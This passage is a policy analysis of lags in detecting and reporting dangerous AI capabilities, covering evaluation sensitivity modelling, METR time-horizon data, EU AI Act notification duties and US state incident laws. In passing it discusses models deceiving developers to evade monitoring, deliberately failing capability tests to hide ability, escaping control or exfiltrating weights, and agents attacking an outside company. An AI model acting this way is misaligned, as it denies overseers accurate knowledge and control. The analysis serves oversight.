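Next, Bova and colleagues let sensitivity fall to 0.1 above level 6, as might happen if evaluators lacked the money to build harder tests. For the weak tests, the sum is now 0.5 × 1 for the level just above the threshold plus 0.1 × 4 for the rest, which is 0.9, and e^(−0.9) is 0.41. The table gives this case and three others. Where the paper describes a result only in words, the value is calculated from the formula.

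| Where the tests are strong | Threshold | Sensitive tests: chance of a miss; average lag if caught | Weak tests: chance of a miss; average lag if caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 5 | under 0.01%; 0.5 | 8%; 1.5 |
| Only below level 6 | 5 | 9%; just under 0.5 | 41%; 1.27 |
| Only above level 6 | 5 | 0.03%; 1.4 | 12%; 2.2 |
| Only below level 6 | about 8 | 82%; 1.0 | 82%; 1.0 |

In the last row, the threshold lies inside the thinly tested region. The paper reports only that the chance of a miss there exceeds 80%, and a threshold of about 8 gives that result. The two sets of tests perform equally badly because they have the same sensitivity above level 6.

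The average lag is a poor guide on its own because it includes only the crossings that the tests catch. When testing thins out above level 6, the weak tests get worse, yet their average lag falls from 1.5 to 1.27 because they now miss many crossings they would have caught late. With weak tests everywhere, half of all crossings, including those missed at first, are caught within 1.4 periods. With thin testing above level 6, that takes 2.9 periods.

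### Why tests beyond the threshold matter

A single imperfect test can miss a crossing, so it is useful to also have tests for dangers well past the threshold at which a rule requires action. These harder tests give evaluators more chances to notice the crossing as the system improves. Suppose the threshold is the ability to take over a small company network. A model that could do this might fail the test because of a bad prompt. If evaluators also have a test on a larger network, a later version may pass that one, which shows that it has crossed the threshold too.

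The second and third rows of the table show the size of the effect for the weak tests. Strong testing up to level 6 with little beyond it misses 41% of crossings, while little testing up to level 6 with strong testing beyond it misses 12%. The second approach is slower, though, because its tests have only about a 10% chance of revealing the crossing before danger reaches 6. It also lacks the warning that tests below the threshold provide, so evaluators have little idea how dangerous systems are becoming and may be unprepared when an alarm comes.

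Bova and colleagues therefore recommend splitting a fixed testing budget between the hardest tests and tests near the current estimated frontier. In their analysis, spending only near the frontier lets the shortfall grow steadily, and spending only on the threshold hides the trend towards it. The recommendation is sensible, but in one simulation, developers under market pressure quickly cut spending on new tests. The estimate stays accurate while the early tests still cover current systems, then falls far behind just past the threshold. Years of accurate results could make evaluators overconfident just before the tests stop working.

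### The assumptions

Bova and colleagues say their assumptions are unlikely to hold in practice. The most obvious simplification is their use of a single scale. A model can be far along in hacking and poor at biology, and a combination of moderate abilities may be more dangerous than any one of them. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects time horizons across economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. METR's latest measurements, published by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), include tasks that call for judgement. Models did much worse on these than on coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by models useful. A regulator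 would need a separate scale, with its own sensitivity, for each danger.

The model also has no false alarms, so greater sensitivity comes free.

The assumption about repeated tests affects the numbers most. Bova and colleagues assume that results persist. If the tests at level 5.5 revealed nothing in one system, they reveal nothing in its more capable successor, and new information comes only from tests that the successor has just become able to pass. If developers stopped improving a system that had crossed the threshold undetected, repeating the same tests would never reveal the crossing. Under the alternative described in a footnote, each new system gives fresh results on every test above the current estimate. With one round of testing per level, the weak tests that thin out above level 6 would then miss 3% of crossings instead of 41%.

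The true value probably lies between these figures. According to METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeating a test helps when results vary by chance but does little when a model fails the same task every time. Evaluators who suspect that a test missed a capability would do better to change the test or improve elicitation than to run it again.

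How long a lag measured in levels of danger lasts depends on how fast the system improves. If a level takes six months, a lag of 1.5 levels lasts nine months. At twice the pace, which METR found at Anthropic, it lasts four and a half months, but the system gains just as much ability. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, though Infobae reports that it had little confidence in that conclusion. The model also assumes continuous testing, so any wait between rounds would add to the calculated lag.

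Nobody has measured k for a real set of tests. Bova and colleagues considered Apollo Research's tests for scheming (the pursuit of hidden goals by deception) and METR's software tests, and concluded that it is difficult to infer sensitivity from such results. Yet *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) notes that safety arguments often treat a model's failure on a test as a sign that it probably cannot cause harm.

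Testers can at least calculate how little a failed test rules out. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, treat a claim of inability as a hypothesis test and calculate how many failed attempts it takes to conclude that a model's success rate is below a stated level. If attempts are independent, ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a 5% success rate takes 59 straight failures, and ruling out 1% takes 299. Their sequential method, which lets testers stop once the evidence is strong enough, needs up to 40% fewer attempts on average when the capability is absent. They found that several widely cited reports of inability rested on too few attempts to support the policy claims based on them.

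### Simulating the lag in calendar time

Paolo Bova, the preprint's first author, replaced the abstract scale with data in a three-page follow-up, *On Forecasting Lags in AI Risk Evaluation* (2025). He simulated how late evaluators on a limited budget would notice that a model's time horizon had passed a set length. He defines the detection lag as the median extra time before detection, given that detection happens. Like the preprint's average, this median leaves out missed crossings, so a bad set of tests can still have a short lag.

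The simulation starts from METR's 2025 data and has four steps:

1. It forecasts model ability every three months from 2025 to 2030, assuming that the time horizon doubles about every seven months. At each date, a logistic curve gives the chance of success on a task from the time the task takes a human.
2. It estimates what testing will cost. In METR's data, doubling the length of a task roughly doubled the cost of having a model attempt it.
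3. It defines a full evaluation as one whose tasks range from those the model solves 90% of the time to those it solves 10% of the time. Evaluators who cannot afford all of it drop the hardest tasks first.
4. It draws tasks at random from those that remain, has the simulated model attempt them, and repeats this many times under different budgets.

Because a task's cost doubles when its length doubles, the longest tasks use most of the budget. Halving the budget therefore only roughly halves the maximum task length, for example from 100 hours to about 50.

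Bova compared two ways of judging from test results whether a model has crossed the threshold. The "business-as-usual" method adds up the success rates at each level of difficulty, giving harder levels more weight, and checks whether the total has reached a set score. METR's logistic estimator fits a curve to success rates against task length and finds the length at which the model would succeed half the time. The threshold was a time horizon of 2²⁰ seconds, or about 291 hours. Bova calls this roughly two weeks, which is right if counted at 24 hours a day, but it is more than seven 40-hour working weeks.

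The logistic estimator detected the crossing on time even under large budget cuts. The business-as-usual weighted score worked well only with close to a full budget. With less, it detected the crossing later, and the chance of not detecting it by 2030 rose. The logistic estimator fits a curve to the shorter tasks, so it can still estimate performance on the longer ones that evaluators dropped, while tasks that nobody ran add nothing to the weighted score. Bova recommends wider use of the logistic estimator, which requires evaluators to record how difficult each task is.

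That advice is mostly sound, but the simulation favours the logistic estimator because the simulated models succeed and fail according to a logistic curve, the same kind that the estimator fits. The assumed doubling time is also out of date. Newsroom America gives METR's figure as four months. Going from the 12 hours that METR estimated for Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026 to 291 hours would take 32 months at Bova's rate and 18 at the faster one.

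When a test has little data on its longest tasks, a model's estimated horizon can depend heavily on the curve fitted to its results. In a March 2026 post on its methods, METR (2026) tried a range of reasonable curves and found that some reduced recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%. It also replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. The model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the improved results on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper. A halt rule with a 10-hour trigger would therefore have stopped the model based on its real results but not on the improved ones.

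The task suite had the fewest tasks at the lengths where a threshold would matter most. After METR (2026) enlarged it in January, only 31 of its 228 tasks were 8 hours or longer, and METR had timed humans on just five of those. No task exceeded 30 hours, so Bova's threshold would have been almost ten times as long as the longest one. METR warns on its tracker that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

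According to Newsroom America, the update by Kinniment and colleagues adds tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than those in the original suite. That extends testing in the direction the Bova model supports. But the estimates are rough. METR's analysis in March suggested that 80% of them fell within a factor of four of the true length, so a task rated at 100 hours could take a skilled person 25 hours or 400.

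## The European duty to notify within two weeks

The EU's AI Act mainly bases its notification deadline on the number of operations used to train a model, which a developer can count. A deadline that starts when a dangerous capability appears is hard to enforce, because nobody can yet measure a model's danger reliably. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model's training passing 10²⁵ operations, or within two weeks of learning that it will. The Commission can therefore learn of a powerful model before its training starts, but the notice need not describe what the model can do.

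### Which models the duty covers

The European Commission's pages *Article 51* and *Article 52* give the law as amended to 27 July 2026. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

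High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission expects this level to change as models improve, according to its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The definition therefore compares models with each other instead of setting a fixed level of danger. A model that could guide a novice towards a biological weapon might fall outside it if the best models were far enough ahead. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

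The count covers nearly all computation that adds to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the computation used to generate all 100 counts. The count excludes testing, failed experiments and the training of a larger "parent" model from which the developer distils a smaller one.

Developers may estimate total training compute with an error of up to 30% of the figure they report. A model honestly estimated at 8 × 10²⁴ operations, below the 10²⁵ threshold, could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, above it.

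### When the two weeks start

Article 52 requires notice "without delay" and within two weeks at most. The two weeks run from the day the model meets the condition or from the day "it becomes known that it will be met". *Recital 112*, a section of the Act's explanatory text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains the earlier starting point. Developers allocate computing power before a large training run, so they can know in advance that the run will cross the threshold.

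The Commission asks developers to estimate a model's total training compute before pre-training starts. A developer whose estimate is above 10²⁵ floating-point operations should notify the Commission within two weeks. A developer with a lower estimate should keep tracking actual and expected compute use throughout the model's life, and notify if the forecast rises above that threshold.

In this invented example, a developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice plans a 100-day training run of 4 × 10²⁵ operations at a constant rate. The model gains a dangerous capability partway through.

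| Date (2027) | Event | What the Commission must have received |
|---|---|---|
| 15 February | Developer settles the training plan | |
| 1 March | Training starts; deadline for the notice | The compute estimate |
| 26 March | The run passes 10²⁵ operations | Nothing new |
| 5 April | Deadline for the developer's risk framework | The framework, with its forecasts of future risk |
| 20 May | Crossing of the danger threshold | Nothing new |
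| 9 June | Training ends | Nothing new |
| 1 September | Release in the EU | The report on the model |

If the two weeks ran only from the day the model passed the line, the notice would be due on 9 April, 39 days later. With the earlier starting point, the Commission knows about the run 80 days before the crossing, but the first document that must describe this model's risks arrives 104 days after it. The Commission knows from the notice which developer to question during those 104 days. Whether it learns of the capability sooner depends on its questions or on the developer's willingness to talk. The Commission says it expects "proactive reporting" and encourages informal contact during training, but sets no dates for either.

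### What the notice contains and how to contest it

The notice must show that the model meets the condition. In practice, the developer must give the estimated number of operations, to two significant figures, and describe how it arrived at that estimate. A notice with the figure "4.0 × 10²⁵" and a page on chip usage would apparently be enough.

The developer may argue in the same notice that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof. The guidelines ask for the model's actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advise including other relevant facts, such as the model's architecture, training data and the tools it will use. The Commission will therefore often learn more about a model's abilities from a developer that contests the classification than from one that accepts it.

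Existing or planned safeguards are not a valid argument against the classification, because the Commission treats them as a way of managing the risk, not as evidence that there is none. Contesting the classification does not suspend the developer's obligations. Before rejecting the arguments, the Commission must send the developer a draft decision, give it access to the file and let it respond. Article 52 sets no time limit for the decision. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the obligations end on the day it tells the developer. The developer must notify again if the facts change substantially.

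When the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the developer can ask for a reassessment only after six months and only with new reasons.

### Incident reports and the Code of Practice

Article 55 separately requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*. The Commission counts an incident as serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. It also counts serious cybersecurity breaches "related to the model or its physical infrastructure", including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. An attack by a model on an outside company, such as the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, probably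 qualifies, though the wording is open to dispute.

Like the American state deadlines, the Article 55 deadline depends on an incident, so a test result alone doesn't require a report. If a developer finds in a contained test that its model can take over a corporate network, it doesn't have to report the finding, because nothing has yet gone wrong.

Article 55 sets no deadline in days. The deadlines come from the voluntary Code of Practice, whose signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. Signatories have two to 15 days to send a first report, depending on severity, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The period starts on the day the company learns that its model was involved. *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a guide from the law firm BCLP, gives the two shortest periods.

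| What the incident caused | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The company must then send updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. A company that has not signed the Code has only the phrase "without undue delay" to follow. It also cannot rely on the Commission's draft guidance on incidents involving high-risk AI systems, which, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* points out, covers a different duty, under Article 73.

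Signatories must also give the AI Office two documents whether or not an incident occurs. One is the framework, the company's general plan for assessing and reducing systemic risk. The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), requires a company to confirm its framework within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before releasing the model. The company must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it.

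For each risk that a company has divided into tiers, its framework must include an estimate of when it will have a model above the highest tier its models have reached so far. This is the closest the European rules come to an early warning of a dangerous capability, but the company makes the estimate about its own future models and may give it as a range of dates or a probability distribution. A company must reassess its framework every 12 months, or sooner if, for instance, one of its models develops materially different capabilities. The Code sets no fixed deadline for finishing that reassessment, so there is no fixed period between a company discovering a new capability and the AI Office learning of it.

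The other document is the model report, which companies send before release and generally update at least every six months for their most capable models on the market. They must update it sooner if their reasons for considering the risks acceptable no longer hold.

### A dangerous model below the compute line

Read literally, Article 52 covers any model with high-impact capabilities, however little computation was used to train it. Under the Commission's guidelines, however, until it adopts new criteria, a notice is required only when training passes 10²⁵ operations or after a large modification of a model that already has high-impact capabilities. On this view, a developer that discovers expert-level hacking ability in a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ operations has no duty to notify. If the model matches the best in the world, it still counts as a systemic-risk model from that moment, so the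 developer must assess its risks and report incidents but need not tell the Commission that the model exists.

Distillation makes this case realistic. A small model trained on a larger one's outputs can gain much of its ability, but the computation used to train the larger model does not count towards the smaller one's total. The European Commission partly acknowledges the problem, since its *General-purpose AI obligations under AI Act* describes the 10²⁵ threshold as under review.

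The Commission can designate a model below the threshold on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, which has 60 independent experts, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. The criteria include capability evaluations, the number of users and access to tools. This power works best for released models, which the panel can test. For an unreleased model, the Commission would usually need a tip from the developer or one of its employees.

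Article 51 lets the Commission add benchmarks to the criteria, which would be a more direct solution. If it added a hacking benchmark, a developer whose model reached the qualifying score would have to give notice, however much compute went into training it. But under Article 52 the two weeks run from the day the model meets the requirement, which can be months before anyone tests it, so a developer could miss the deadline without knowing it had begun. Starting the two weeks from the test result would be fairer, but the testing lag would then delay the notice, and a developer could put off the test. A count of operations avoids both problems, which is a good reason to keep it alongside any benchmark.

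### A model that crosses after further training

The Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run starts as work on the same model. If pre-training takes 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the developer later plans 2 × 10²⁴ of reinforcement learning, the total will be 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the two weeks start when the developer knows the extra training will happen. But if the model was already above the 10²⁵ threshold, further training requires no new notice, even if it gives the model the ability to take over networks. The developer would have to cover that ability only in its risk assessments and, if it has signed the Code, in its framework and model report.

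Under the guidelines, a company that further trains another company's model becomes the provider of a new model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵. If the original is a systemic-risk model and the company cannot find out or estimate its training compute, the company can use a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴, as the threshold. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. The improvements that Davidson and colleagues surveyed typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, which is less than a thirtieth of the threshold. A group that fine-tunes an open-weight model for hacking would almost certainly not have to notify the Commission.

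### A model used only inside the company

The Act's obligations fall on "providers", meaning those who place a model on the EU market. The European Commission's *General FAQ* counts internal use as placing a model on the market when the internal process is essential to a product or service for others, or when it affects the rights of people in the EU. An internal model that runs a company's customer support would qualify, but one that only helps its researchers design the next model probably would not, though the distinction could be unclear for a company whose product depends on that research.

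According to the European Commission's FAQ *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Act's explanatory text exempts ordinary models used only for internal processes, but not models with systemic risk. That suggests the Act should cover a powerful internal model. But the FAQ describes the duty to notify as applying to models "to be placed on the EU market", and the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Only a court could settle this conflict.

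A company that plans to sell its model in Europe must notify before training ends, even if the model then spends months in internal use. Anthropic's three unreleased models of 2026 would fall under this rule if they passed the threshold and the company intended to sell them there. A company that trains a model purely for its own research, or keeps it out of Europe, has a reasonable argument that it has no duty to notify. If it later decided to sell the model in Europe, the two weeks would arguably start with that decision, long after the model's capabilities appeared.

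### Enforcement since August 2026

The duty to notify has applied since 2 August 2025. The Commission expected developers that were already training a systemic-risk model for release to notify by 16 August 2025, but it had no power to fine them until 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safety measures, and restrict or recall a model. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before their release. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. Failing to notify can lead to a fine, though the Commission may make it smaller if the company adheres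 to the Code.

Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal information requests on 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August and describes two groups of requests. One group asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. In October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) described those companies' replies as concerning safety and security. Mondaq's account is more detailed and probably more accurate. If it is, most of the early requests had little to do with dangerous capabilities.

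*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission has also threatened stronger action. On 11 September, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, its spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases". No fine, recall or finding of late notification appears to have become public by early December. This is weak evidence about whether companies notify on time, because the enforcement powers were only four months old and the Commission does not have to announce that a notice came late.

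Even a prompt notice would not let the Commission quickly halt a training run. The restrictions and recalls that Regnier mentioned keep a model off the market, and the guidelines list no power to stop training. The Commission might argue that a pause counts as one of the "mitigation measures" it can request, but that reading is untested. A developer could comply with a recall in Europe while continuing to train the same model elsewhere.

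## American state deadlines that run from an incident

American states start their reporting deadlines from an incident, such as a model causing a death, whereas the EU starts its main deadline from a count of training operations. California's law is already in force, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. None of them sets a fixed deadline for a developer that finds in testing, before anyone is harmed, that its model has passed a danger threshold. No federal law sets one either, although for about fifteen months a presidential order required the largest developers to hand over test results.

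### The federal order of 2023

In October 2023 President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their training activities, their security measures and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour. Companies had to report a dangerous test result even if nothing had gone wrong. The order required these reports on an ongoing basis but set no deadline in days. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

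McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the Illinois threshold of 10²⁶ operations mirrors the one in the order. California and New York use the same threshold. None of the three states adopted the order's duty to report test results as they arise.

Congress does not appear to have passed a replacement by early December 2026. When Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law in July, he said that Congress and the president had been unwilling to pass similar legislation because many of them were "captive to special interests", according to the Springfield Business Journal.

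Each state law lets the state designate a federal rule with equivalent or stricter incident reporting requirements. A developer that follows the designated rule then meets the state's reporting duty. In California and Illinois, the federal rule need not require any reports to the state. New York requires developers to send it copies of their reports at the same time as they send them to federal authorities.

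### The three state laws

California's first attempt, a 2024 bill called SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut down their models and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, followed in September. It relies on disclosure and does not let the state stop a model's training or release.

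California's SB 53 applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations or have begun to. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If they discover that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. That authority need not be the Office of Emergency Services, which may therefore learn of the most urgent incidents after the police do.

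New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has nearly the same definitions but a 72-hour deadline. Governor Kathy Hochul signed a first version in December 2025 and the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) also sets a 72-hour deadline, and it requires developers to report incidents to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The annual audits start in 2028 and check whether a company has complied with the law's safety framework requirements, which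 include following its own framework. The auditor does not have to test the company's models or check whether it reported incidents on time.

New York and Illinois also have the 24-hour rule.

All three laws may also leave a gap during training. They define a frontier model as one that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer plans a 100-day run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations at a constant rate, the laws, read literally, do not treat the model as a frontier model until day 50. The developer would not have to report an incident on day 30, even though it is already a frontier developer. California and Illinois encourage developers to report incidents involving smaller models but do not require it. A regulator or court might reject this reading, since it makes little sense to cover a company that has only started training a model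 but not the model itself.

### What counts as a critical safety incident

The three laws share a list of four kinds of incident:

- **Theft or tampering:** someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or copies them out, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- **Catastrophe:** "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped to make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control.
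- **Loss of control:** a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.
- **Deception:** a model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception does not count if it happened in an evaluation designed to elicit it.

A test result showing that a model can take over a corporate network, or can guide a novice towards a biological weapon, fits none of these categories. The first three require actual harm. Deception does not, but it covers what the model did to its developer rather than how capable the model is. The deadline therefore does not start when the developer recognises that a model has crossed a capability threshold, and the reporting lag can continue until somebody is harmed.

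The deception category can produce odd results. Suppose a model deliberately fails a hacking test to hide its ability. The test was designed to measure hacking, not to elicit deception, so the developer arguably has to report the episode if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If a model with the same ability had passed the test openly, the developer would have had nothing to report.

Theft is a more serious omission. If a criminal group copies the weights of a model that can break into networks, no deadline starts under the theft category until somebody is killed or injured. By then the group may have made more copies. A break-in that causes only financial damage would count as a catastrophe only if the damage exceeded $1 billion. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have been reportable only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company to get past its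 controls.

California's act defines an incident by a closed list of four kinds, and a court would probably not add a fifth, even though the act directs courts to interpret it liberally. The Legislature's findings suggest a broader purpose than the list covers, because they state that incident reporting helps the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

New York could require more reporting without a new law. The RAISE Act lets its new office consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". The office could use this power to require developers to report each threshold crossing within a set number of days. A developer might challenge such a rule by arguing that the act's examples concern matters such as follow-up information on incidents and copies of company frameworks.

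### The lost duty to disclose exceeded thresholds

An earlier draft of SB 53 came closer to requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed amendments, described in its analysis *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), that would have required developers to include capability thresholds in their safety protocols and in the transparency reports they publish for each released model. Developers would also have had to disclose when a model exceeded a threshold and document their response.

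The 5 September version no longer contained the clause. According to the committee's September analysis, the bill's backers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The changes listed in the analysis include simpler disclosure requirements and the merging of the definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk", but the list does not mention the threshold clause by name. Business groups, including the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed the bill, while Anthropic supported it.

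The remaining requirements are weaker. A large developer's framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its thresholds, and its transparency report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results. A company could comply by saying it judged the risk acceptable, without stating plainly that the model had passed a threshold.

The original clause would probably not have shortened the detection lag much, because the transparency report is due only when a developer releases a model. A company that used a dangerous model internally for four months would apparently not have had to disclose the crossing in a transparency report during that time. The clause would have helped more if it had set a deadline running from when the company recognised the crossing.

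The definition of an incident also narrowed in the same period, according to the two analyses. In July, any theft of a model's weights counted, even if it hurt no one. Loss of control counted if it damaged property, and deception counted even if it did not show a higher catastrophic risk. The narrower definition probably matters more for the detection lag than the loss of the threshold clause, because under the July definition a stolen model or one that had escaped control would have started the 15-day clock. The maximum penalty also fell from $10 million to $1 million.

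### When the clock starts

SB 53 does not define "discovering". An incident might be discovered when an engineer first sees evidence of it, when a safety team understands the evidence, or when senior staff accept the conclusion. The last reading is easiest to defend in the deception category, because somebody has to judge whether an episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and that can take weeks.

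In New York, the 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or from when it learns facts sufficient for a "reasonable belief" that one has. A court would probably apply the earlier date, even if a developer argued that it could choose the later one, because that choice would leave the words about reasonable belief with almost no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by using only reasonable belief. This is a better test than discovery because it depends on what a reasonable person would conclude from the facts, so a company cannot delay the deadline by postponing a meeting.

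In this invented example, a model used inside a company deceives the company's monitoring system on 1 March 2027. An engineer notices strange log entries on 10 March. By 17 March the safety team has enough evidence for a reasonable belief that the episode is a reportable incident, and on 31 March a review committee concludes that it is. The report is due on 20 March in New York and Illinois. In California it is due on 25 March if the engineer's observation counts as discovery, but on 15 April if only the committee's conclusion does.

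All of these dates depend on when the engineer read the logs. If nobody had read them until June, every deadline would have moved to June or later. The deadlines run from when the developer learns something, and none of the laws sets a date by which it must look. A developer that reviews its logs every day will have more to report, and sooner, than one that reviews them twice a year, so under any of these definitions a company that dislikes reporting has a reason not to look.

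Several things weaken this incentive. Companies need to find faults in their own models to make them work, and an accident that a review would have prevented could expose them to lawsuits. American courts sometimes treat deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it, though deliberate avoidance is hard to prove. Large developers must also describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents, and they can be fined for breaking those frameworks. But each company writes its own framework and could promise few reviews. In Illinois, an annual audit should reveal that a company skipped promised reviews, though possibly many months later.

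A "should have known" test would address the problem more directly. American rules on breaches of health records treat a breach as discovered on the first day that an organisation knew of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. If the state AI laws used this test, a company that left its logs unread for three months could already be late when it read them. Reasonable diligence would be hard to define, though, because there is no agreement in the field on how often to review logs or how thoroughly to test.

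A duty to report threshold crossings would create the same incentive not to test for them, so it would need to come with a fixed testing schedule.

The penalties do little to offset these incentives. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue of $500 million and 0.005% of $20 billion. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. All three laws apply these penalties only to "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no penalty under these provisions if it doesn't.

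### Routes that do not need an incident

Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models. This is the only regular report to a state agency under these laws that could reveal a dangerous capability before release and before any harm. The summaries are due every three months by default. In California, a developer can set another "reasonable" schedule by notifying the Office of Emergency Services, whereas in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to the change.

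In the first invented timeline in this report, the developer recognised the crossing on 26 April 2027 and told the regulator on 6 May. If it had waited for a quarterly summary due on 30 June, the reporting lag would have been 65 days instead of 10. If the regulator had still taken three weeks to understand the news, the detection lag would have risen from 87 days to 142.

Even then, the summary might not mention the capability. It covers the risk from internal use, which a company could judge to be low because its safeguards are strong. An agency that received only this conclusion would not know that the company was relying on safeguards to contain a model that could take over networks. The July version of SB 53 would have required companies to publish these assessments, allowing outside experts to question them, but the final law makes the summaries confidential.

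An employee could also tell the state. California and Illinois protect employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk. No harm has to have occurred, so these employees could report a capability that their company has no duty to report. The RAISE Act has no equivalent section. California's protection does not cover contractors, because legislators removed them from the bill before it passed. Legislators also removed a provision in the July draft that barred developers from using contracts to stop outside organisations that assess catastrophic risk from disclosing it to the attorney general. Outside evaluators are among the people most likely to find a dangerous capability that a developer missed, so these changes weakened the one route that depends on neither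 an incident nor the company's cooperation.

### Arguments over short deadlines

The case for 72 hours over 15 days is strongest when an incident is ongoing. If a model has escaped its developer's control, it may copy itself or attack other systems during the 12 extra days that California allows. A state that hears early can warn likely victims and preserve evidence. Short deadlines also give a company less time to settle on a version of events that suits it. The first report can be incomplete, since all three laws require little more than the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description, and let companies amend the report later.

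A short deadline may produce poor early reports. Three days may be too short to tell whether a model deceived its developer or malfunctioned, and lawyers may remove anything useful from a hurried report. Because amendments are optional, a vague first report might be the only one. The EU's Code of Practice addresses this by requiring regular updates and a final report. American states could do the same and keep the short deadline.

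The office receiving the reports may also fail to keep up, and none of the three laws sets a deadline for reviewing them. Suppose an office has four analysts, each working 20 days a month, and a report takes two days to check. The office can handle 40 reports a month. If 60 arrive, the backlog grows by 20 a month, and after six months a new report waits behind 120 others, which take three months to clear. Meeting the 72-hour deadline would then do very little to shorten the detection lag.

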